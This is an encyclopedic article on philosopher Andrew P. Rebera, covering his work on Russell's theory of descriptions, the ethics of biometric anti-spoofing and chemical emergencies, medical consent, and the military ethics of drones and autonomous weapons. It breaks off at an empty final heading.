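# Andrew P. Rebera: a philosopher's career from Russell's logic to security ethics and AI risk

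## Who Andrew Rebera is, and his early work on Bertrand Russell

Andrew P. Rebera is a philosopher at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, the university of the Belgian armed forces. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him as part-time regular faculty there, specialising in military ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of technology and artificial intelligence (AI). His earliest dated publication, from 2009, is on Bertrand Russell's logic and gives his affiliation as the University of Sussex. He then worked on ethics in European security research projects. He published on biometric identification and emergency response in 2014, on security ethics again in 2019, and on medical consent in 2021. In September 2022 the academy began a project on AI and military ethics with partners including KU Leuven, and its website profile lists Rebera as a researcher on the project. Since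 then he has written on how people respond to harm from autonomous machines (2024 and 2025), on the ethics of soldiers (2025) and, as fourth of seven authors, on popular arguments against the idea that AI threatens human survival (2026).

PhilPeople has the abstract of Rebera's thesis on how Russell arrived at his theory of descriptions, but doesn't list its title, year, degree or university, or any earlier degrees. Sussex is a reasonable guess for the university, since he was affiliated there in 2009. The thesis may not have been a doctorate, because an academy record from March 2023, *Virtues and duties in networks of military practice*, refers to a doctoral project on military ethics by "Mr Andrew Rebera".

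### Russell's theory of descriptions

A definite description is a phrase like "the so-and-so" that is meant to pick out exactly one thing, such as "the tallest man in Iowa" or "the first line of the poem". Such phrases cause trouble when nothing fits them. France has no king, yet anyone can understand the sentence "The present King of France is bald", and a badly informed person could believe it, so it is unclear what the sentence is about. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that phrases like this one refer to objects that do not exist. Russell, the British logician, wanted to avoid such objects, and in his 1905 article "On Denoting" he worked out how to do without them. Philosophers disagree about whether Russell founded analytic philosophy, but Stevens (2019) writes in *Russell on Denoting and Language* that even the doubters treat the theory in that article as a pivotal moment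 in its formation.

Russell's idea was that "the present King of France" does not stand for anything, not even when France has a king. The sentence as a whole is shorthand for three claims:

- At least one person is now King of France.
- At most one person is now King of France.
- Whoever is now King of France is bald.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Descriptions* gives the general form of "The F is G" as ∃x(F(x) & ∀y(F(y) → x = y) & G(x)). This means that there is an x that is F, anything that is F is that same x, and x is G. France is a republic, so nobody satisfies "is now King of France", and any sentence of the form "The present King of France is G" is false. Such a sentence is still meaningful, and its meaning doesn't depend on a non-existent king.

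The analysis also handles a related puzzle. If "The present King of France is bald" is false, then "The present King of France is not bald" ought to be true, which seems to imply that there is a king and he has hair. Russell replied that "not" can apply either to the whole sentence or only to "bald". On the first reading, the sentence means that it is not the case that France has exactly one king and he is bald, which is true. On the second, it means that France has exactly one king and he is not bald, which is false. The same distinction explains how a person can truthfully say that the present King of France does not exist without having to refer to him.

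The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to this result in 1950. He argued that a speaker who calls the present King of France bald takes for granted that there is a king, and since there isn't one, the remark is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not present the objections to Russell as fully answered. The detail that matters for Rebera's purposes is that no line of the three-line version contains anything that corresponds to "the present King of France". Russell called such a phrase an incomplete symbol because it contributes to the meaning of sentences but means nothing alone.

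### The thesis: descriptions and "the Contradiction"

Introductions to Russell's theory of descriptions usually motivate it with puzzles about nonexistent kings, identity and what people can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same, and sets aside in a clause the theory's role in Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. Rebera's thesis is about that role. He argues that the theory's discovery and the way it works are best understood in light of Russell's struggle between 1903 and 1905 with a paradox he called "the Contradiction".

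Russell hoped to derive mathematics from logic, and his plan relied heavily on classes (collections, such as the class of all cats). Most classes are not members of themselves. The class of cats, for example, is not a cat. But some classes apparently are members of themselves. The class of everything that is not a cat is itself not a cat, so it belongs to itself. A contradiction arises with R, the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it must meet the condition for membership, so it is not a member of itself. If R is not a member of itself, it meets that condition, so it is a member of itself. The reasoning relies on nothing more unusual than the assumption that every condition has a corresponding class.

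One of Russell's attempts at a way out, the "substitutional theory", does without classes altogether. Russell thought of a proposition as a complex with real things in it, so that the proposition that Socrates is human has Socrates himself as a part. The theory then runs like this:

1. Take a proposition p, here that Socrates is human, and an item a that occurs in it, here Socrates.
2. Put something else in the place of a. With Plato in that place the result is true. With the Eiffel Tower it is false.
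3. The things that give a true result are exactly the humans. So "Plato is a member of the class of humans" can give way to "The result of putting Plato for Socrates in p is true".

Russell wrote p/a for a starting proposition, p, and the item to replace in it, a, and called this a matrix. He used matrices in place of classes and "propositional functions", which are roughly sentences with a gap in them, such as "x is human", and can produce a paradox of their own. A matrix is a notation for two things, p and a, together with an instruction to replace a, and is not itself a thing.

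Try to restate the Contradiction in these terms and it falls apart. To say that the class of humans is a member of itself, one would have to put p/a in the place of Socrates, and there is no single item p/a to put there. The attempt does not even produce a false sentence. Talk about classes of classes is still possible, but it takes a larger matrix with two items to replace at once, and that matrix will not fit into its own slots either. (Russell gave the theory up within a few years, after he found that he could construct a different paradox inside it, this time about propositions.)

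The substitutional theory constantly uses phrases such as "the result of putting Plato for Socrates in p". These are definite descriptions, so the theory needs an account of how the word "the" works in them.

When Rebera wrote, scholars already knew reasonably well that the two projects were related. The common explanation was that the theory of descriptions showed Russell how to do without certain entities. He had rewritten sentences about the present King of France so that they no longer seemed to refer to such a person, and he could do the same with sentences about classes. Rebera objects that Russell's earlier theory would have let him eliminate classes just as well.

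In that earlier theory, set out in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), a phrase like "the present King of France" puts a "denoting concept" into the proposition. The proposition is then about whatever the concept denotes, not about the concept itself. Someone who says "I met a man" does not mean that they met a concept. Some denoting concepts denote nothing. Cohen (2022), in *Denoting Concepts and Ontology in Russell's Principles of Mathematics*, notes that interpreters only properly realised this fairly recently, and that some of them think these empty concepts let Russell avoid commitment to Homeric gods and chimeras. If "the present King of France" can express an empty concept, it is hard to see why "the class of humans" could not. On that view, Russell already had the means to drop classes in 1903.

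Rebera argues that the new theory added a new conception of analysis. This is most naturally read as a point about how to analyse a sentence. Under the 1903 theory, an analyst goes through the sentence phrase by phrase and finds the ingredient that each phrase contributes. "The present King of France" contributes one ingredient, which denotes nothing. Under the 1905 theory, the analyst rewrites the whole sentence, and afterwards the phrase has no ingredient of its own. A matrix such as p/a needs this treatment, because we can say what a full statement containing it means but not what it stands for by itself. If Russell had still expected every meaningful phrase to contribute an ingredient, he would have had to find one for p/a. That ingredient would have been a new thing available for substitution, which was the source of the original trouble.

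This argument is attractive, and it explains why the breakthrough came in 1905 and not two years earlier, which the common account does not. Its weakness is that Russell may not have noticed that he could eliminate classes with the old theory. If he didn't, the theory of descriptions may still have mattered to him as a device for elimination, whatever else it brought. Settling this would take evidence of what Russell was thinking month by month, and his published work from those years contains little.

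Rodriguez-Consuegra, in *The origins of Russell's theory of descriptions according to the unpublished manuscripts*, had also begun from the paradoxes, and held that their discovery led Russell to reconsider the kind of definition he used. Kaplan (2005), in *Reading 'On Denoting' on its Centenary*, had considered how the search for a solution to the Contradiction might have prompted the new treatment of denoting, and called his account "speculation". Rebera added a definite proposal about how the two were linked.

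### The 2009 paper on the "Gray's Elegy Argument"

If Russell already had a workable theory of denoting in 1903, he needed a reason to abandon it. "On Denoting" gives his official reason in eight paragraphs that many readers have been unable to follow. They are known as the Gray's Elegy Argument, after Russell's example, the phrase "the first line of Gray's Elegy", which denotes the line "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day".

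Roughly, anyone who believes in denoting concepts has to distinguish the concept from what it denotes, which here is a line of verse. Stating the theory requires talking about the concept, but each attempt to do so leads to the thing denoted instead. A sentence containing the phrase "the first line of Gray's Elegy" is about the line of verse, because that is how denoting concepts are supposed to work. Using "the meaning of the first line of Gray's Elegy" instead gives the meaning of the words about the curfew, which again is not the concept.

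Whether this is a good argument depends on whether its conclusion follows from its premises (the statements it takes as given) and whether those premises are true. Philosophers call an argument valid if it meets the first condition and sound if it meets both. For example, "Every English poet wrote an elegy; Gray was an English poet; so Gray wrote an elegy" is valid, since anyone who grants both premises must grant the conclusion. It is not sound, because plenty of English poets never wrote an elegy. Its conclusion is still true, which shows that finding a false premise removes one reason for believing a conclusion but does not refute it.

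*The Gray's Elegy Argument*, which Rebera published in the Croatian journal *Prolegomena* in 2009, deals with the first difficulty an obscure text presents, working out what its premises and conclusion are. In it, Rebera disagreed with two established interpreters, Nathan Salmon and Peter Hylton.

Salmon (2005), in *On Designating*, reads the passage as an attack on the thesis that definite descriptions are singular terms, expressions whose function is to stand for one particular thing, as a name does. According to Salmon, Russell argues that this thesis requires a distinction between the content of a description and the thing it designates, but that every attempt to form a proposition directly about the content produces one about the thing instead. The distinction therefore fails, and so does the thesis. This is an argument against Russell's own earlier view only if he held in 1903 that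 descriptions are singular terms, and Salmon attributes that position to him.

Hylton attributes a different view to the early Russell, a principle of "truth-value dependence". Roughly, a proposition containing a denoting concept is true or false because of another proposition that contains the denoted thing itself. For example, "The teacher of Plato was wise" would be true because of a further proposition that contains Socrates himself. Hylton suggests that the Gray's Elegy Argument makes sense once readers assume that Russell accepted this principle.

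Rebera argues that Russell held neither view, and the 1903 theory gives him some support. Russell used denoting concepts to explain "all men", "every man" and "a man" as well as "the man", and nobody would think that "every man" functions as a name. A theory covering all these phrases does not obviously single out "the" phrases as singular terms. Truth-value dependence also fits badly with empty denoting concepts. If a concept denotes nothing, there is no denoted thing to go into the second proposition, so the truth or falsity of the first has nothing to depend on. A defender of Hylton could answer that Russell failed to see this difficulty, and a defender of Salmon could say that "the" was always a special case.

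If Rebera is right that Russell's 1903 theory did not include the singular-term thesis, Salmon's version of the argument might be sound and still not refute the theory Russell was attacking. Rebera concludes only that interpreters who get the early theory wrong will probably get the argument wrong as well. He proposes to establish first how the theory of denoting concepts relates to the position of "On Denoting", and then to use that relation to guide the reading of the eight paragraphs. This fits his own thesis, which contains a new interpretation of the passage and also treats Russell's earlier theory as the target of its argument.

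Later writers disagree about the passage, though several agree with Rebera that Russell was arguing against his own earlier views. Fernández de Castro and Espinoza (2022) describe it as an apparently devastating objection to the theory of 1903. In a 2019 talk at the University of California, Irvine, *Two Theories of Meaning in Russell's 'Gray's Elegy' Discussion*, the philosopher Ian Proops argued that Russell was attacking two of his own earlier theories, and that readers have struggled because they looked for only one. Cohen thinks interpreters have mostly misunderstood the 1903 theory, which supports Rebera's general complaint, but his own account of the theory may differ from Rebera's.

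In *A Reconstruction of Russell's Gray's Elegy Argument*, Rosenkrantz reads the argument as directed at the German logician Gottlob Frege instead. Frege held that expressions have a "sense" as well as a reference. On Rosenkrantz's reconstruction, Russell objects that an ideal language for Frege's theory would need signs for senses but could never attach those signs to them. Rosenkrantz also quotes Russell's explanation from 1960, in which Russell thought he had wanted to show that "a denoting complex is only a phrase and not a meaning". That sounds much like the doctrine of incomplete symbols, which would support Rebera's reading, but Russell was rereading his article 55 years later and said only that this was how it seemed to him.

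*Interpreting Russell's Gray's Elegy Argument* (Ray 2013) may offer the reading that best fits Rebera's thesis. Ray thinks it too strong to say that Russell proved denoting concepts inconsistent, or the theory of them incoherent. On Ray's reading, the passage shows the old theory to be cumbersome and uneconomical but still logically possible. If so, Russell did not abandon it because it was impossible, which leaves room for the kind of explanation Rebera gives, that Russell adopted the new theory because of what it let him do elsewhere. Ray also observes that the argument still has no canonical reading. Rebera seems to have left the debate there. PhilPeople lists no later work by him on Russell, and his next dated papers, from 2014, are about fingerprint scanners and emergency crews.

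## Ethics inside European security research, 2010 to 2021

From November 2010 to April 2014, the European Union funded TABULA RASA, a research project on the spoofing of biometric systems such as fingerprint scanners. Biometric systems identify people by traits such as their fingerprints, faces or ways of walking. Spoofing means fooling the system with an artificial copy of someone's trait. One example in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, is a "gummy finger" that carries another person's print. The project's engineers wanted to find out how well such copies work, develop countermeasures, and try out traits that are harder to copy, such as veins and heartbeats.

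Rebera worked on the project's ethics for the Centre for Science, Society and Citizenship, with Emilio Mordini, who managed that part. His earliest dated contribution is a set of interview questions from 2011.

### What the project's ethicists did

For its research, the ethics team surveyed existing rules and literature, reported on 31 expert interviews about biometrics and spoofing, and held a workshop in Rome in May 2012. The agenda, TABULA RASA's *SPOOFING and anti-spoofing* (2012), lists three round tables over two days, the first on whether people can trust biometric technology.

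The rest of the job was to monitor colleagues' work. Rebera and Mordini (2013) describe in *Ethical Monitoring Report (Final)* how the Centre reviewed every report the project produced, in draft where possible, along with minutes and emails. The Centre also gave the other partners a form for reporting ethical problems or asking questions, and it reviewed its own monitoring once a year.

Between April 2012 and September 2013, this routine turned up one significant issue. The engineers planned to demonstrate spoofing attacks at a conference in Madrid and in Brussels, which could mean recording volunteers' faces, voices and fingerprints. In March 2013, three months before Madrid, the Centre asked each team what personal data it would collect and how it would get consent. The fingerprint team had already made artificial fingers for three project members and invited contestants to bring gummy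 copies of their own fingers from home. It promised to erase everything the same day. The speech team would discard recordings as soon as its software had extracted what it needed, though it had earlier released some project members' voice data to other researchers, with signed consent forms.

Rebera and Mordini did not exactly see the demonstrations as problems. The teams supplied their own descriptions, so the check depended largely on how candid they were, but it came early enough for them to change their plans.

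### Whether spoofing is always wrong

The experts Rebera questioned included Rafael Capurro, a philosopher who works on information ethics. Some of the nine questions were about culture and society, such as whether an anti-spoofing technique that one culture accepts might be degrading in another. Others were about the project's basic assumption that spoofing should be prevented. Rebera asked whether spoofing is inherently wrong, whether it could ever be justified or even obligatory, and whether a system that nobody could spoof would be morally acceptable.

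Capurro (2011), in *tabula rasa*, answered the first question by defining spoofing as falsifying data to gain an illegitimate advantage. He said that spoofing in this sense is wrong because it uses other people merely as a means. This answer doesn't settle much, since the definition already includes the word "illegitimate". Capurro distinguished spoofing from hiding one's identity to avoid data collection or prevent harm, which he thought could be acceptable. He also thought the law could permit or require a false identity to expose, for example, a child pornography network, provided the decision came under public scrutiny afterwards. As for the unspoofable system, he replied that no technical system is perfect and that pursuing complete security erodes trust.

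Rebera gave his own answer in a paper on anti-spoofing with M. E. Bonfanti and S. Venier, which appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2014. Capurro's main examples were investigators acting for the state. The 2014 paper is more concerned with people whom an authority wants to identify. It compares spoofing with lying, which Immanuel Kant notoriously seemed to forbid in all circumstances. Even philosophers sympathetic to Kant tend to think he misunderstood what his own theory implied about lying, and spoofing is not quite lying anyway, because a spoofer usually doesn't assert anything. The paper accepts that spoofing is deceptive but denies that it is always wrong. If an authority has failed to respect someone's legitimate interests, that person has some licence to deceive it. This could happen in three situations:

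- A legitimate authority has a legitimate purpose but collects so much data, or such intimate data, that it intrudes on people's privacy.
- A legitimate authority uses the system for an illegitimate purpose.
- The authority itself is illegitimate.

"Legitimate" here means both legally and morally justifiable, so a government that won a fair election could still be illegitimate on moral grounds.

The argument seems right. Someone who fools a face scanner to escape a regime that persecutes them has done nothing wrong. It is less clear how bad a system has to be before spoofing it is justified, or what to say about a person who sincerely but wrongly believes that a system is intrusive. Engineers also face a practical difficulty, because a scanner can't distinguish a dissident from a fraudster, and a better countermeasure stops both. Rebera's question to Capurro about the unspoofable system is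 harder than Capurro's reply suggests, because even if perfection is impossible, each improvement makes justified evasion more difficult.

### The guidelines of June 2013

The project's main ethical product was a 96-page set of guidelines. Rebera and Mordini (2013), in *Ethical Guidelines*, mostly left the question of justified spoofing aside, and assumed that the project's systems would be legitimate ones. They identified six groups with a stake in the technology: developers, vendors, the organisations that deploy a system, the people it identifies, regulators, and society at large. They wrote chiefly for developers and deploying organisations, and divided the advice into three phases:

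- **Before deployment**, the organisation decides whether it needs anti-spoofing technology and which kind. It assesses the effects on data protection, privacy and ethics, and writes down its purpose and why less intrusive measures would not do.
- **At initial deployment**, it trains staff, names someone to handle complaints, and reviews the system after a short time.
- **In long-term use**, it repeats the reviews and makes new assessments if it adds anything that collects more data.

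They had considered arranging the advice by countermeasure instead. One countermeasure is liveness detection, which checks that a trait comes from a living person, for instance by looking for a blink. But a chapter of rules for liveness detection would assume that it was appropriate, and whether to use it at all was often the main ethical question.

The case for liveness detection depends on proportionality, the principle in European data protection law that the data an organisation collects must not be excessive for its purpose. Liveness detection may pick up information about a person's health. Whether the extra security is worth this depends on how likely a successful spoof is and how much damage it would do, which vary from place to place. A guard who watches people use a scanner will probably notice a fake finger, so an intrusive liveness check there is hard to justify. The same check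 might be reasonable at an unattended door to a power station. Rebera and Mordini concluded that there could be no "hard and fast principles" that apply without question to every case.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the guidelines prohibit some things in every setting. For example, nobody should suffer harm or humiliation in using a system. The conclusion is more convincing as a claim about how much anti-spoofing technology is justified than about ethics in general.

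Rebera and Mordini listed twelve contextual factors to help organisations judge their own setting. They adapted some from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that whether sharing information violates privacy depends on the setting, the people involved and the kind of information. They also marked where the guidelines would apply in ten use cases, but left the outcomes open.

One of the ten is an automated border gate at an airport. A traveller puts an electronic passport on a reader, then presents their fingers to a sensor and their face to a camera. If these match the data in the passport's chip, the gate opens. If they don't, the gate stays shut and a police officer may check the traveller by hand. An airport thinking of adding liveness detection might fill in the twelve factors like this:

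| Factor | At the border gate |
|---|---|
| General setting | Border control in a particular country |
| Stakeholders' interests | Authorities want security, and passengers want an easy journey |
| Types of information | Fingerprints, faces and signs of life, which the airport should treat as sensitive if in doubt |
| Purpose and necessity | Checking that the passport belongs to its bearer, if no less intrusive method would do |
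| Standards | Data protection law and industry codes |
| Vulnerable groups | Children, and travellers with missing fingers or severe arthritis |
| What is at stake | Illicit entry to the country |
| Cost to the spoofer | Money, time, materials and expertise |
| Other security | Cameras and nearby officers |
| Culture | Norms about uncovering the face or touching a shared sensor |
| Society and politics | Public trust in the authorities |
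| History | Past disputes, such as British opposition to identity cards |

Several decisions follow from the completed table. Travellers who cannot use the sensor need another route that is not much slower and does not single them out. The airport should normally erase the liveness data after the check. It should also list "critical incidents", such as an injury or illegitimate discrimination, that would shut the whole system down until someone had reassessed it.

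The exercise also exposes a fault in the gate as the project described it, which is that the officer's check is optional. Under the guidelines, a competent human should make the final decision whenever the result matters to the person concerned. Refusal at a border plainly matters, so the check has to be compulsory. Consent is also a difficulty, because travellers who can avoid the scanner only by standing in a very long queue have little real choice about using it.

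The method is good at finding problems of this kind but weaker at settling them, because the twelve factors have no set weights and the organisation that wants the system largely decides how much each one counts. Rebera and Mordini tried to limit the organisation's discretion by asking it to consult the people affected and, where it handles sensitive data, to inform the data protection authority.

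They were more definite about secrecy. Vendors should answer honestly when customers ask about a product's weaknesses. Hiding weaknesses to avoid helping spoofers gives little protection, because a spoofer can buy the product and experiment on it, and it leaves customers unable to judge what they are buying. Developers may, however, keep quiet about weaknesses in a technology that nobody is using yet, since a bad reputation could keep it from reaching the market.

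### Ethical decisions in a chemical emergency

Rebera's other 2014 paper, written with Chaim Rafalowski, is about large chemical incidents, where people have minutes to act rather than the months a border authority has to fill in a table. Rafalowski had been the national CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) officer of Magen David Adom, Israel's ambulance service, for more than 15 years.

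The dilemmas came from Rafalowski's experience. Parents may try to break through a cordon to reach their children in a contaminated school. Contaminated people may refuse to undress and be hosed down, or try to leave, which would spread the chemical. Rescuers in protective suits can't examine patients properly and may have to decide whom to treat first by seeing who is moving. Standard procedures for securing a scene may not be enough for a commander who has to decide how much force to use on a frightened parent.

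Rebera and Rafalowski begin with consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In its simplest form, a commander would choose the option in which the fewest people would die. This is quick, but it ignores people's freedom and dignity, which make the cases feel like dilemmas. Duty ethics judges conduct by whether it follows certain rules, and would have the commander identify the rights at stake in each option and weigh them against one another. That is difficult even for philosophers who have time to think. If some rights are absolute, the commander might also find that every option is forbidden.

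Their compromise borrows the idea of "side constraints" from the political philosopher Robert Nozick. Rights set limits on what the commander may do, and within those limits the commander only has to count lives. In practice it works like this:

1. Before any emergency, the service decides which rights and values set the limits.
2. At the scene, the commander discards any option that breaks one of them.
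3. The commander estimates how many people would die under each remaining option.
4. The commander chooses the option with the fewest deaths.

Suppose the parents at the school are pushing against the cordon. The commander could let them through, have officers hold them back, or have officers threaten to shoot. The service's limits rule out the threat. The commander expects two deaths if officers hold the parents back and six if the parents go in, since some would collapse inside and others would carry the chemical out. The officers should therefore hold them back. If there were too few rescuers and the parents could get many children out alive, the estimates might be reversed, and then the commander should let them in.

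Rebera and Rafalowski recommend a consequentialist method for emergencies of this kind, without claiming that consequentialism is the correct theory of morality. They argue that the method can lead to acceptable actions even if some other theory explains why those actions are acceptable. They also admit that commanders may be unable to predict deaths with any confidence, and that two options may rank equally.

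The limits are the harder problem. If respect for a person's freedom is a strict limit, officers can never hold a parent back, which is the wrong answer in the case above. If the limit is loose enough to allow restraint, much of the ethical work is deciding how loose to make it, which the paper leaves to the emergency services and future research. Strict limits can also rule out every option, which was one of the complaints against duty ethics. The paper acknowledges this and then defends the method mainly as simple.

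The method may also be hard to apply under the heavy stress and mental load of a chemical attack. The paper cites research that links consequentialist judgement with slow, effortful thinking, and other research in which stress and mental load interfered with such judgement. Training might help, and the best argument for the method may be that a service can do the difficult thinking beforehand and rehearse the rest.

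### The 2019 chapter, medical consent and the gap in the record

In 2019 Rebera returned to the subject as sole author of a chapter on building ethics into CBRNE security, where the E adds explosives. In it he objects to the obvious approach of listing every activity involved and writing ethical guidance for each. PhilPeople gives two of his reasons. Every decision in the field has an ethical side, so the list would be extremely long. People in the field also often fail to distinguish ethical issues from societal ones, which makes it hard to know what the guidance for each item should cover. His earlier work supports the first objection, since the border gate needed twelve factors for a single use of one technology. A list of activities would still not tell a commander what to do when a new situation arose.

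In *Premature consent and patient duties* (2021), Rebera and Dimitris Dimitriou discuss patients who choose a treatment before they see a doctor, rely on an unreliable source such as a bad website, and will not change their minds when the doctor gives them better information. Doctors need not provide medically inappropriate treatment, but it is less obvious what the patient has done wrong. J. K. Davis, who introduced the term "premature consent" in 2018, thought such patients were incompetent and misinformed. Rebera and Dimitriou reply that a competent person can misjudge a source on one occasion or simply be stubborn. In their view, patients have a duty not to obstruct doctors in upholding the integrity of their profession, and a duty to take part in shared decisions in good faith. Premature consent patients fail in the second duty because they will not reconsider some of the beliefs and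 values behind their choice.

Rebera also wrote a 2012 article with Mordini in the *Review of Policy Research* on constraints on the use of biometric identification. Two more EU projects part-funded his 2014 papers. SAPIENT, on rights and ethics in surveillance technology, supported the one on anti-spoofing, and CATO, on CBRN crisis management, supported the one with Rafalowski. A third project, EDEN, produced *Ethics and Law for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear & Explosive Crises*, the book that contains the 2019 chapter, according to a review by Atienza Macías (2019). These sources do not establish what post, if any, Rebera held on the three projects.

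Rebera was listed with the Centre for Science, Society and Citizenship as late as September 2013. The 2021 paper gives his affiliation as AND Consulting Group in Brussels, where Dimitriou had been a director. The firm advised on ethics, privacy and data protection, according to the Cyber and Data Security Lab's staff biography *Dimitris Dimitriou*. No reliable public source shows where Rebera worked in the years between, when he joined the firm, or when he left it.

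## Military ethics and AI at the Royal Military Academy and KU Leuven, from 2022

Rebera's recent work grew out of "Ethics and AI. From Moral Virtues to Duties?", a project about soldiers who operate autonomous or partly autonomous weapons. It started in September 2022 with Belgian defence funding and runs until November 2027. Armies tend to describe a good soldier as brave, loyal and honourable. These terms belong to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it shows. An operator who watches a machine do the fighting may rely less on bravery and more on clear rules, which would bring the job closer to duty ethics. According to the Royal Military Academy, the project aims to analyse how operators' virtues change and whether a shift towards duty ethics occurs. The academy expects the changes to affect training, education, recruitment and selection.

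The academy leads the project, with KU Leuven, the University of Namur and the Belgian Navy as partners. M. Dewyn and A. Salatino are the promotors (the academics in charge), and Rebera and S. Spoerl are the researchers. Dewyn, Rebera and Spoerl also organised a two-day event on new military technologies in February 2026, according to the Royal Military Academy.

### Rebera's position in Brussels and Leuven

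No public source gives the date Rebera joined the academy. The earliest dated record of him there is his talk *A Narrative Approach to Responsibility Gaps*, given at a Brussels workshop on 31 January 2023. He may have joined the project at its start or a few months later.

His link with KU Leuven is also unclear. Two of his 2025 papers list its Institute of Philosophy as his second affiliation, after the academy's Department of Behavioural Sciences, without indicating whether he has a post at the institute, is a visitor or is enrolled as a student.

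The doctoral project that the Royal Military Academy recorded in March 2023 was part of the virtues and duties project. It concerned the effect of AI and autonomous technologies on "hybrid approaches" to military ethics, so it appears to be separate from the thesis on Russell. The record does not include an awarding university, and no public source shows whether Rebera completed the doctorate. The notice for his May 2024 talk at the academy, *Do Autonomous Weapon Systems Disrupt Military Ethics?*, lists him as "Dr." without giving the basis for the title.

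### What a soldier's ethics rests on

Officers usually learn several ethical theories and a "hybrid" decision procedure that combines them. A captain might check a planned strike against the laws of war, estimate the casualties, and then ask what an honourable officer would do. In *Hybrid ethics and the good soldier* (2025), Rebera accepts that such procedures are valuable to soldiers in difficult situations, but denies that they can be the foundation of military ethics. Soldiers can interpret and apply principles only if they already have more basic commitments. If the strike is lawful and would save lives but the captain thinks it dishonourable, the three checks don't determine which of them should prevail. Rebera's 2014 method for chemical emergencies had a similar gap, since it left the emergency services to choose the limits on what a commander could do.

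He proposes a virtue ethics based on the concept of "the good soldier" as the foundation for military ethics education. Conscripts, sergeants and generals receive very different ethics education but have to work together, so he thinks the whole programme needs some unity. He calls his virtue ethics "non-reductive", which suggests that it doesn't try to derive every other moral consideration from the virtues.

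The best objection is that rules give a local population some security about how soldiers will treat them, as Olsthoorn observes in *Ethics for Drone Operators*. The ban on torture, for example, holds however expedient torture might seem, and armies don't leave the matter to a soldier's discretion. Villagers can know what the rules forbid even though they can't inspect a soldier's character. Rebera could answer that a good soldier obeys the ban too, and that interpreting most rules takes good judgement. The second point is true of many rules, but a ban on torture is useful largely because it leaves so little to interpret.

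### Weapons that remove the risk

On a common but contested view, soldiers may kill one another in war because each threatens the other. In 2002 the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that, since armies try to remove every threat to their own side, an army that succeeded would lose its justification for killing. In *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025), Rebera and Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, think there are good grounds to reject the strong version of Kahn's claim. They set aside cases so one-sided that the killing might be illegitimate, and ask what happens to military ethics in the remaining cases, where drones or autonomous weapons greatly reduce the risk to one side.

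They argue against the view that armies must substantially rethink the traditional martial virtues. They also argue against the view that rules should replace virtues as the main guide for soldiers who fight at little risk, a shift posed as a question in the project's title.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that the old military virtues no longer fit drone pilots. A pilot thousands of kilometres from the fighting has nothing to fear, so courage has no role. Pilots do not share danger with their comrades, which leaves little room for loyalty. Killing people who cannot shoot back seems dishonourable. Mercy requires compassion, and Sparrow doubts that a figure on a screen can inspire it. Pilots also often kill as part of a team, so the choice to spare someone may not be theirs.

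Rebera and Wood have a reply on each virtue:

- **Courage:** Many soldiers fear disgrace more than death, and military training has always tried to overcome whatever stops people from helping their comrades.
- **Loyalty:** Soldiers learn to be loyal to a regiment or a country as well as to the person next to them.
- **Honour:** A soldier may fire on enemies who are running away, even though they can't fire back at that moment.
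- **Mercy:** In 2023 a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by raising his hands and pleading. The crew guided him to Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact said later, "I still felt sorry for him".

The reply on loyalty is convincing, but the one on honour is less so. Fleeing soldiers can regroup and attack the people who fired at them, whereas a distant drone pilot's target can't. Anitin's case is good evidence that a screen doesn't prevent compassion. But officers conferred and gave the order to take him prisoner, which is close to Sparrow's point about teams. Ukrainian pilots also work near the front in constant danger, as Rebera and Wood acknowledge, so the case is little evidence about people who fight without risk.

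Sparrow's strongest point is about courage. He grants that drone operators may need moral courage, but says that this isn't a distinctively martial virtue because they don't "go to war". In *Killing from a Safe Distance*, Olsthoorn also calls physical courage largely obsolete where unmanned systems are in use. Rebera and Wood describe an earlier exchange about courage between Sparrow and another philosopher, Jesse Kirkpatrick, as a deadlock. They answer that physical courage was only ever part of what armies taught. This advances the argument a little, though they concede that the physical part no longer applies to some operators.

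The argument for rules comes mainly from Marcus Schulzke. Rules make soldiers' behaviour more uniform, and it is easier to check whether someone obeyed a rule than whether they acted virtuously. Soldiers in battle may have no time to interpret complicated rules, but remote pilots do, so armies can give pilots more rules and more demanding ones.

Rebera and Wood answer that rules are clear mainly in easy cases, where virtue gives a clear answer too. In hard cases, rules need as much interpretation as virtues do. If a rule gives a simple instruction where a thoughtful person sees a serious difficulty, that is a reason to distrust the rule. They also accuse Schulzke of a double standard, because he looks at a soldier's motives when he assesses virtue but only at behaviour when he assesses obedience to rules. They argue that the two are equally easy to check if both are judged by behaviour alone.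 This seems hasty, because a military court can test whether a pilot fired on someone who was surrendering but would struggle to test whether the pilot was merciful enough.

They themselves think very little changes. Remote operators have more time, more rest and less stress, so they can think harder about moral questions, and others should be less forgiving of their mistakes. Norms have adjusted to new weapons before. A church council banned the crossbow in 1139 as "hateful to God", but soldiers were still brave and merciful after it came into use.

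Rebera and Wood are just as critical of the standard case for virtue ethics. Suppose a soldier must decide whether to break off an attack to rescue a wounded comrade. Defenders of virtue ethics often say that a soldier of good character will see at once what to do, while a rule-follower is still looking for the right rule. But a well-trained soldier will find the rule just as fast in an easy case, and good character won't produce an instant answer in a hard one. Both soldiers need practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a situation and deliberate well about it, which any plausible ethical theory can accommodate.

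This fits awkwardly with *Hybrid ethics and the good soldier*. In the paper with Wood, Rebera suggests that people have mistaken the need for practical wisdom for a reason to base ethics courses on virtue ethics, and that teaching a particular theory matters less than teaching core values. In his own paper from the same year, he wants virtue ethics as the foundation of military education. He could hold both views if the theory underlies the course without being taught in it, but it would then be hard to say what difference the theory makes to a recruit.

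The paper with Wood also discusses autonomous weapons less than drones, and its best examples have a human pilot. A weapon that selects its own targets removes the moment when an operator could show mercy. It would also remove some of the practice through which soldiers are supposed to acquire practical wisdom.

### When nobody is to blame

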